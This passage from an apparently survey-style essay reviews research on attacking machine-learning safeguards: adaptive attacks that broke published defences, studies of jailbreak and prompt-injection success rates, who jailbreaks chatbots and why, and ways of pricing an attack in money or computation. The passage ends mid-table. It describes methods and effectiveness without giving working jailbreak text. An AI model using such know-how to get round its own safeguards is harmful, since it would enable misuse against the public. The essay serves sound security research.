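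In line with the approach of Apruzzese and colleagues, the researchers wanted a defence that made Magika hard enough to attack that it was no longer the weakest part of the system, even if it could still be broken. They considered training it on attacked files, as Madry and colleagues had proposed, but accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15-byte changes. They also tried keeping the public model and giving Gmail a privately retrained copy. Attacks that were developed on the public model and changed 10 bytes then worked on the private copy only 35% of the time, but attackers could regain most of their lost success by training several substitute models.

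The chosen defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail, scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it and adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. Attackers could still get through if they obtained both the key and the private model, or if they could make many queries. Changing many bytes at random also sometimes fools the defended model.

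### Why testers use stronger attacks than criminals do

The best argument for worst-case testing is that defences that did not work have repeatedly passed weak tests. This argument does not depend on criminals computing gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed that all nine resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, by accident or design, while leaving the model's mistakes in place. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, each under the rules its inventors had set.

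One of these defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its inventors had said it was computationally impossible to run a stronger attack that covered many more of the random choices. Their own best attack had left the model with 32.8% accuracy, but the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero. Another team combined the training method of Madry and colleagues with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that the training method achieves alone.

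The second team's own results contained a familiar warning sign, since the attacker with less access did better. Pictures altered using a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, whereas an attack with full access left it at 80%. A bad gradient test can therefore give false confidence about the unsophisticated attackers whom Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Athalye and colleagues accordingly recommend adaptive attacks, not simply the use of gradients.

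They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is persuasive when the difference is a few seconds, but less so when it is between an afternoon and several months of skilled work, which Common Criteria evaluators would score very differently.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives a more general argument for assuming full access. It is about SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras that a leading security conference had accepted. Carlini changed one line of its test code, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras revised the code three times, and each time Carlini found faults that invalidated the results.

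In their reply, Diallo and Patras said that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model, and that they had left attacks designed specifically against SABRE for future work. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can always ignore them, so a threat model with full access already includes every attacker with less. In the notation for worst-case harm, if B is the set of attacks open to the weaker attacker and A the set open to the stronger one, then B lies inside A and

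the maximum of h(a, S) over B ≤ the maximum of h(a, S) over A.

A safeguard that holds against the strongest possible attacker also holds against weaker ones, so nobody has to predict which weaker attackers will turn up. Carlini adds that if resisting a fixed list of attacks were enough, hundreds of published defences would already count as robust.

The inequality is true, but it only compares attackers who differ in what they know and have the same freedom to act. Nobody could have used it to predict that random lines could defeat the digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues tested, because those lines broke the limit on small changes. The inequality is also useful mainly when a defence passes against A, because a defence that fails against A may still stop most of the attackers in B, or none of them.

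### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, researchers were again testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks, this time with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed or adapted attacks for each of 12 published defences. Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, but most are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it acts against its user. The researchers used automated searches and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

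| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the rest |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

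Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, compared with 96% in this study. Nasr and colleagues warn that the defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The evidence about deliberate misuse by a model's own user is therefore narrower than the headline number suggests, although both of those defences failed almost completely.

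Human attackers did even better than the automated search, succeeding 100% of the time on a selected subset of tests, compared with 69% for the search. The human figure counts a test as a success if any contestant beat it, so it reflects the best result from a large group rather than a typical contestant's performance. The contestants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, but these totals do not show how many attempts failed.

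Gradients matter much less for attacking language models than for attacking image models. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other methods, including attacks written by people. They now largely agree with Apruzzese and colleagues on this point. The strongest known attacker of a language model is often a person writing creative prompts by hand, as many real jailbreakers do.

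They still disagree about how much the effort an attack takes should matter. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a large computing budget and say they were studying whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was. They would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. Three members of the team, Nasr, Carlini and Andreas Terzis, had also worked on the Gmail study, published the same month, which judged its defence by how much harder it made an attack. The two approaches are consistent because an engineer repairing a product has to decide whether a change is worth making, while someone checking a published claim of near-zero success only needs to find out if it is true.

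### Two separate questions

Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is which attacks people use today. Incident reports, the phishing pages and the practitioner survey suggest that attackers mostly use simple tricks and rarely, if ever, compute gradients. A company needs this information to decide which threats to spend money on. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers can still be valuable, since such attackers are more common.

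Criminals' habits are poor evidence about which test will reveal that a defence is weak. A tester wants the method most likely to find a fault, whether or not a criminal has ever used it. The fixed attacks that MetaSecAlign resisted were realistic in one sense, because somebody had once used them successfully, but they revealed almost nothing about how the defence would do against someone trying to beat it.

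The rarity of gradient attacks in intrusion detection may be a good reason not to buy an expensive defence against them, but it does not justify accepting a defence that its inventors tested only with random noise. Similarly, a well-funded research team's 96% success rate does not measure how often ordinary users succeed. Nasr and colleagues broke all the filters, but say that filters can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers and are worth having as one part of a larger defence.

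A company choosing between two filters that have both been broken needs to know how many of its attackers would adapt, which an adaptive test cannot measure. Records of past attacks give only a partial answer, because those attackers had no reason to work around a filter that did not yet exist.

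## What studies of jailbreak users found, 2022 to 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone who could write a sentence could try to get around a model's refusals, and many people posted their attempts online. Researchers collected these posts, analysed millions of chat logs, questioned users and read criminals' forums. They found mostly amateurs who put in little effort. However, an attacker with serious plans has good reasons to avoid appearing in any of these records.

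### People who post jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), named after an early and widely copied jailbreak, was the first systematic study of jailbreaks from the public internet. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks.

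They identified jailbreak prompts mainly by the users' own labels. On Discord and two of the Reddit forums, they took posts tagged with words such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". They also counted every prompt on the forum and the website devoted to jailbreaking. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks, so the labels are consistent, but a prompt could be labeled a jailbreak even if it didn't work.

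Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most were amateurs. Another 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, refined and posted jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine jailbreaks each and contributed roughly 18% of all those shared. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

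These figures describe people who post jailbreaks, and many more may use them. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts had shared a jailbreak there. Nobody knows how many of the other members copied what they read. Copying a jailbreak takes almost no skill, so very many people may be able to use one even if only a few can write a good one.

### How well the posted jailbreaks worked

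Shen and colleagues then tested whether the jailbreaks worked. They took 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, which they checked by hand. They also sorted the jailbreaks into families with similar wording and picked five from each of the 11 largest. They put every question to a model five times with each of these 55 jailbreaks:

13 × 30 × 5 × 55 = 107,250.

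So the test set of 107,250 "questions" contains only 390 different ones. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question, and not if it refused or only described the topic in general terms. The researchers tested six models, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| Prohibited use | Success with no jailbreak | Average over 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
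| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 uses | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The overall average of 68.5% overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered many of the questions without one. For political lobbying, using a jailbreak made an answer slightly less likely, because some jailbreaks confused the model. For fraud and other crimes, though, jailbreaks usually got GPT-3.5 to comply with requests it otherwise nearly always refused.

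Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. An attacker did not need to find the most popular jailbreaks, since 16 of the 129 the researchers sampled from the smaller families also succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5.

OpenAI then appears to have responded. The 55 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 10.3% on the version of GPT-3.5 released in November 2023, down from 67.1% on the June version, and about 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time. The November version refused even to add one and one when the request included one of these jailbreaks, which suggests that it was reacting to the jailbreak's text regardless of the question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

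A safeguard of that kind is weak against rewording. The most effective jailbreak still worked 47.7% of the time on the new version, and small automatic changes to the wording raised the best result to 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to improve on a jailbreak's original success rate, although that rate was often low after the patch. Three jailbreaks from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

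The patch would have stopped most people who paste in an old jailbreak and give up when it fails, but not someone willing to try a few variations.

Separate filters showed the opposite pattern, reducing the success of the best attack more than the average. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks a model's answers, lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by only 9.1 percentage points but lowered the rate of the most effective jailbreak by 43.1 points, so a defender who looked only at the average would have underestimated the filter's effect on that jailbreak.

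### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary conversation?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used a much larger sample and reached a more optimistic conclusion. It combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 chatbot conversations. Most came from general users, but some came from hacking contests at the DEF CON security conference and from a site where people shared their strangest ChatGPT conversations.

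The researchers had too many conversations to read, so they sorted them with software that scores text for toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, and they labelled the rest normal.

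They then calculated 12 measures of complexity for a subsample of 103,981 conversations. These included message length, variety of vocabulary, how much the text could be compressed, how hard it was to read, how well a language model could predict its words, and how many people and things a reader would have to keep in mind.

With samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the researchers looked at the size of each difference. They used Cliff's delta. If X is the score of a randomly chosen text from one group and Y the score of one from another group, then

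δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means one group always does. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference, in length, was 0.20, which means a text from one group would be longer than a text from the other about 60% of the time, ignoring ties.

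Creo and colleagues also report that the complexity and toxicity of users' messages barely changed over time in WildChat, the largest of the datasets with dates. The toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, probably because OpenAI had updated its models. They conclude that attackers' progress is "bounded by human ingenuity" and there is no endless arms race between attackers and defenders.

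The measurements are useful to filter designers because they suggest that statistical complexity will not distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary messages. The conclusion about ingenuity is much harder to accept.

Much of the problem comes from using toxicity to identify successful jailbreaks. Someone who politely asks for help making a pathogen, and gets it, may have a conversation with no toxic language, which would count as normal, while someone who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply would count as a successful jailbreaker. Creo and colleagues chose to ignore intent because it is hard to measure, but an attacker who hides their intent well might be unusually skilled.

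Shen and colleagues ran a different toxicity scorer on the answers that each family of jailbreaks produced. It rated only 0.01% of answers from the most widespread family as toxic, compared with more than 22% from a family that told the model to swear. If Creo and colleagues' scorer behaves similarly, it would miss nearly every success of the most widespread family, one of the best-known jailbreaks of 2023.

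The complexity of a jailbreak's text also differs from the difficulty of the attack. The combination to a safe is short and simple, but finding it may take a long time. For this reason, smartcard evaluators score the effort of discovering an attack separately from that of using it. A chat log usually contains only the use, and someone may have copied a long jailbreak in seconds or spent weeks finding a short one.

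Even an accurate measure of attackers' effort would not show why they did not try harder. If simple jailbreaks work, attackers do not need complicated ones. A better test is whether attackers work harder when a safeguard improves, and the evidence is mixed. WildChat users' messages did not become more complex after June 2023, but the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates. Three months are too few to establish a pattern, and longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful.

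Creo and colleagues also argue that complexity is bounded because none of their measures followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Yet the two alternatives they fitted, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. Without a power law, very complex jailbreaks should be rarer, but they would still be possible.

Creo and colleagues call the situation a "fragile equilibrium" that may not last, warning that ordinary users could copy a sophisticated attack that researchers publish. Most people's limited ability to invent attacks does not limit harm if they can use attacks invented by others.

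### Why people try to get round refusals

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models, including professors, security testers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). They first approached the people who posted most about jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others.

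Most of the jailbreak users studied broke models' safeguards out of curiosity or for amusement, usually in their own time. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what the models might be used for and wanted the public to see how easily the safeguards failed. A few were paid for this work or hoped to be.

None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to cause harm, but this is weak evidence about attackers in general. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were unlikely to admit to crimes. They also studied people who share their methods openly, and defined the activity partly by its lack of malice. The interviews are good evidence of what motivates hobbyists, but they cannot show what share of attackers are hobbyists.

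The interviews reveal a problem with counting harmful requests. Some interviewees treated jailbreaking as a game in which the goal was to get a recipe for methamphetamine, ideas for crimes or advice on tax evasion, and one challenged friends and family to play. In a chat log, these requests could look the same as those of a drug maker or a tax evader. A benchmark based on such requests can measure whether a safeguard blocks them, but not how many people would act on the answers.

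A survey gives a better idea of how common the behaviour is. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024 and questioned 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter of these, 231 people, had tried to get a chatbot to answer after it refused, or roughly two-thirds of those who reported a refusal.

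People who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot named three motives about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting particular information. Some had innocent reasons for wanting the answer. One wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Men, and people who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly, were more likely to have tried. But in a statistical model that included these and other traits together, none predicted who had tried.

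If these proportions hold for the whole country, about 9% of UK adults had tried to get round a refusal by mid-2024. Shen and colleagues found only 803 accounts posting jailbreaks in a year. The comparison is loose because Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether the attempts succeeded or the requests were harmful, and their definition is broad enough to include rephrasing a question. Still, public posts account for only a tiny part of these attempts.

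### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, studied harmful uses of AI rather than jailbreaks. They collected 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, involving tools that generate images, audio and video as well as text. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%).

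In nearly nine out of ten cases that Marchal and colleagues recorded, people used the tools' ordinary capabilities and needed little technical skill. In one such case, fraudsters used AI to impersonate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got the worker to transfer $25 million to them. The researchers recorded four cases of jailbreaking, all in research demonstrations. They found only two real-world attacks on AI systems themselves. One was meant to stop AI companies from using artists' work without permission, and the other to give people an uncensored chatbot.

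A perfect defence against jailbreaks would have prevented few of these cases. Some did not break the tools' rules, so safeguards that enforce those rules would not have stopped them. However, journalists are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a chat in which someone obtained help with malware. A jailbreak may also leave no trace in the finished product, since a phishing email looks the same whether or not a jailbreak was used to write it. Marchal and colleagues accept that the true number of attacks on models may be higher.

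### How much skill attackers have

Jailbreaking does not seem to require technical training. Inie and colleagues describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to jailbreak language models. Some participants with no background in computing succeeded, although those who said they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

A criminal who can jailbreak a model may still be unable to use it to commit a crime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 cybercrime forum discussions that mentioned AI or related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort all the discussions by topic and closely analysed 3,203 of them. One researcher also read more than 20,000 others.

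Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold as having no safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

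Jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots also became harder. After late 2024, forum members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Many turned to models they could run themselves, which were slower and generally less capable. Jailbreaks keep working on these models because nobody updates them. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of much of the AI industry, concluded that safeguards were making large-scale use by beginners harder.

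Experienced programmers got more out of AI than beginners did, mainly by using ordinary chatbots for routine coding that needed no jailbreak. Beginners often could not spot or fix errors in the code, and ready-made criminal tools served them better. The skill needed to use a chatbot's answers may therefore have limited harm more than the skill needed to get them, at least with the models available up to 2025. A model that does the whole task itself would weaken that limit.

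Hughes and colleagues regard laboratory jailbreaks as a poor guide to crime because a well-equipped research team can do things that forum members cannot do or would not find worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues raised the same objection about gradient attacks. The objection applies to the low-level criminals in Hughes and colleagues' study, who mostly reuse other people's tools. The study did not cover organised crime groups or governments.

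The researchers accept that the most capable users may have little reason to post about their successes. But they argue that success would bring prestige and help sellers advertise, so more evidence of it should have appeared. Forum members did discuss successful uses of AI in other areas, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. The argument is reasonable for people who sell tools or want a reputation, but much weaker for someone planning a single serious attack, who has nothing to advertise.

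### Who is missing from the data

These researchers also counted different things, so their figures cannot be combined into one estimate.

| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Prompts that people had labelled or shared as jailbreaks | 9.3% of shared prompts |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations in which the user's messages scored as toxic | 5.0% of conversations |
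| Grosse and Ebert | People who had tried to get an answer after a refusal | About 25% of weekly users |
| Marchal and colleagues | Jailbreaks in media reports of misuse | 4, all by researchers |

Each method also over-represents certain people. Public posts come mostly from hobbyists, who want others to see their work. Chat logs come mostly from free services. About 89% of the conversations Creo and colleagues studied came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of conversations recorded on free chatbot websites. These collections contain nothing from paying customers' private accounts or from people who run a model on their own computer.

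It is unclear which way WildChat's mix of users distorts the result. WildChat did not require an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, but users had to agree to have their conversations recorded, which would put off anyone careful. Creo and colleagues' subsample has a different bias. They drew as equally from all six datasets as the numbers allowed, so contestants at a hacking conference make up a far larger share of the subsample than of the original two million conversations.

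Attackers who publish nothing are the most likely to be missing from these studies. Shen and colleagues saw a mild version of this on Discord, where some users asked others not to share certain jailbreaks on public sites, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers saw these requests only because they found the servers through a public directory, so they would have missed any better-hidden group.

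A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let r_E be the chance that an expert attacker posts publicly and r_C the chance that a casual one does. Then

ratio of experts to casual attackers in the data = true ratio × (r_E / r_C).

In the earlier example of two invented safeguards, one attacker in 100 was an expert. If a casual attacker is 40 times as likely to post, experts make up about one in 4,000 of the attackers a researcher sees. That is below the break-even share of about one in 2,600, so a researcher who trusted the data would wrongly choose safeguard A over B.

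Collecting more posts would not help, because a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The researcher needs independent evidence about r_E, or a source that does not depend on attackers choosing to post publicly. Developers' records of banned accounts come closer because a company can examine private conversations, but they include only the people it caught.

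## Measuring what an attack costs, 2024 to 2026

Researchers cannot count undetected attackers, but they can estimate what one would have to spend to succeed. The evasion cost of an attack is the time, money or computation spent getting past a model's safeguards. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups added this measure to tests that had mostly recorded how often attacks worked. Their figures vary from seconds of computing to hundreds of dollars or hours of expert work, partly because the groups had different attackers in mind.

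### Limits on strange text and computation

Image researchers had limited how far an attacker could alter a picture, but jailbreak researchers had no agreed limit. Some automated attacks add gibberish to a request, while others produce fluent sentences. The computation they need also varies enormously. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed common rules for comparing these attacks.

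Their main limit is on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. The estimated probability that token v follows token u is

P(v | u) = C(u, v) / C(u),

where C(u, v) is how often the pair appeared and C(u) is how often u appeared. An eight-token stretch of text contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

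(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

If every pair had a probability of one in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. Under the rules, no eight-token stretch of a jailbreak may have a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

The attacker sends a single message and cannot remove the developer's standing safety instructions, but may inspect the model's weights. Boreiko and colleagues also measured the computation each attack used in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, so that the results would not depend on hardware. They adapted five known attacks to the perplexity limit and tried them on ten open models.

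| Attack | Designed to write fluent text? | Average success without the limit | Average success after adapting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search) | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG (gradient search) | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDan | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The limit blocks the original versions of PRS and GCG almost completely, so a tester who used only those versions would have ranked the fluent attacks first. Once Boreiko and colleagues adapted them, PRS and GCG ranked highest again, although others had often dismissed these attacks as impractical because their text looked so odd. The limit still reduced their success, most of all on the older model Llama2-7b, where PRS fell from 82% to 63%.

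Boreiko and colleagues used simple counts rather than a language model to judge how natural the text was. This was partly because a language model would have made every attack require more computation, and they feared that the added computation would look like robustness. Later researchers, by contrast, treated the resources an attack requires as a kind of protection.

These rules describe a rather unusual attacker. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from Reddit and Discord were mostly written in sentences, so a limit on gibberish would rarely affect the people who use them. Those people also had no access to ChatGPT's weights.

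### Has worst-case research taken too large a share?

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, objected to assuming that kind of attacker. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreak research has the wrong priorities and should start from what real attackers might do.

The attacker in this research often has a model's weights but uses them only to search for a jailbreak, a message that gets past the model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues think this is unrealistic for both closed and open models. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, and its developer can ban people who keep sending suspicious requests, so a realistic test should limit the number of queries. Someone who does have the weights has little need for a jailbreak, because retraining the model for a few steps is generally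 enough to break its safeguards. Wang and colleagues still think full access is useful when a developer tests its own model before release.

They also want more research on attacks that unfold over a conversation. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain very vulnerable to these attacks. Filters now handle single-message attacks fairly well, and the harder ones tend to exploit isolated faults that a developer can patch quickly.

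*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar argument. Its abstract says that worst-case optimisation "has its place" but takes up a disproportionate share of the literature, given that people can write jailbreaks by hand far more easily than they can alter pixels. It also says that many benchmarks do not match current safety policies. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a benchmark may count an answer as a successful attack when the developer meant to allow it.

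Neither source measures how much of the literature is about worst-case attacks, so "disproportionate" is a judgement. The case for studying conversations has better support. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tried seven kinds of conversational attack on a small open model, and the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time on average. The best existing defence reduced this to 31.4%, and their own reduced it to 14.5%. They also report the attacker's effort per successful jailbreak, which papers on defences usually leave out.

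But this is also an argument for a better worst-case test. The strongest possible attacker would hold a conversation if that worked better than a single message, so a test that allows only one message does not measure the worst case. The proposal to limit queries departs further from worst-case testing, because it excludes some successful attacks as too expensive or too conspicuous to matter.

### Total spending divided by successes

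The simplest way to calculate the cost of an attack is to divide the total spent on attempts by the number that succeeded. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this the expected cost per success in *When Success Rates Mislead*.

expected cost per success = total spending / number of successes

Suppose each attempt costs $2 and 4% of attempts succeed. A hundred attempts cost $200 and produce about four successes, so each success costs $50. Dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate, $2/0.04, gives the same answer.

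The $50 is an average, so an unlucky attacker will spend more. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who spends $50 on 25 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance of success takes 74 attempts, or $148.

Irregular gives two examples from its own hacking challenges. A leading model solved a cryptography problem in only 1.7% of runs, but at $3.81 a run that comes to $224 per success, which many criminals could afford. On a harder task, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. These tests measured ability and did not involve jailbreaks, but the cost of a successful jailbreak can be calculated the same way.

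The measure suits attackers who can try many targets, retry freely and lose little when they fail. It is a poor guide to a government hacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block that route. The figure also changes as prices fall and differs between a skilled group with its own tools and a beginner with none.

If no attempt succeeds, the calculation divides by zero, so Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

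An average over independent attempts is a poor measure for jailbreaks because they can be reused. Even an attacker's first success may require no search if somebody else has already found a jailbreak that works. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past this model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

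### Success as a function of computation

Money is a natural unit for someone who pays a company for each query. For people who run a model themselves, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured computation instead, citing the work factor from older security research. Running a language model takes roughly

2 × N × L operations,

where N is the number of weights and L is the length of the text in tokens. The researchers added up the operations used by the target model, by any second model that helped write the attack, and by the model that judged the answers. For each number of queries up to ten, they plotted the share of harmful requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computation spent per request. They called the result a risk-compute curve, and summarised it by the computation at which the success rate first reached 50%.

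Their comparison of a small and a larger version of Qwen2.5, an open model, gave these results in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Cost of 50% success, 0.5 billion weights | Cost of 50% success, 7 billion weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Known templates (JailBroken) | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

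An attacker who wanted to save computation would use the templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries on the larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size protects it much better against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little.

The 20-fold increase offers little protection. Most of it comes from running a bigger model, which has about 15 times as many weights and needs correspondingly more compute for each step of a gradient search. The attacks are also quick. On a single graphics card, a gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours, or one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took roughly 9 to 18 seconds. A difference between seconds and minutes can affect which attack someone picks, but it would hardly deter anyone.

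Special safety training on a model with four billion weights raised the compute the template attack needed for 50% success only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, and it increased the success rate of gradient attacks from 36% of requests to 67%. The researchers suggest that the training had covered attacks in natural language but not the odd strings that a gradient search finds. In the trained model, getting an answer to a hacking request also took about a fifth as much compute as getting an answer to a harassment request, so an average across requests can hide how little compute an attacker needs to get the more dangerous kinds of help.

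Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite when an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten queries. But ten steps is very few for a gradient search. Menon and Cheng (2026) ran the same kind of attack for 250 steps in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. Some of the "infinite" costs might turn out to be ordinary in a longer test.

Menon and Cheng counted something else, the calls an attacker makes to the target model, because each call gives the developer another chance to notice. They score each successful attack as

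1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum allowed. An immediate success scores 1, and one that uses every call scores 0.8.

The idea is sensible, but the penalty is arbitrary and probably too small. If each call carried a 1% risk of a ban, an attacker would have about an 82% chance of completing 20 calls without being banned, but only about an 8% chance of completing 250. Menon and Cheng did not test any detection system, so the true risk is unknown. For PAIR, their score is exactly 80% of the ordinary success rate on all three models, so it adds no information about which successes came early. An attacker running a gradient search needs the model's weights, so they can run it unmonitored on their own copy.

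### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The most detailed attempt to put a dollar price on breaking commercial models is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI published in July 2026. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The harmful requests they used covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

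Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 from the blocks that usually work. They first tested each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tested it on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests (54).

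An answer counted only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. This test is much stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal, but nobody checked whether the details were correct.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
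|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

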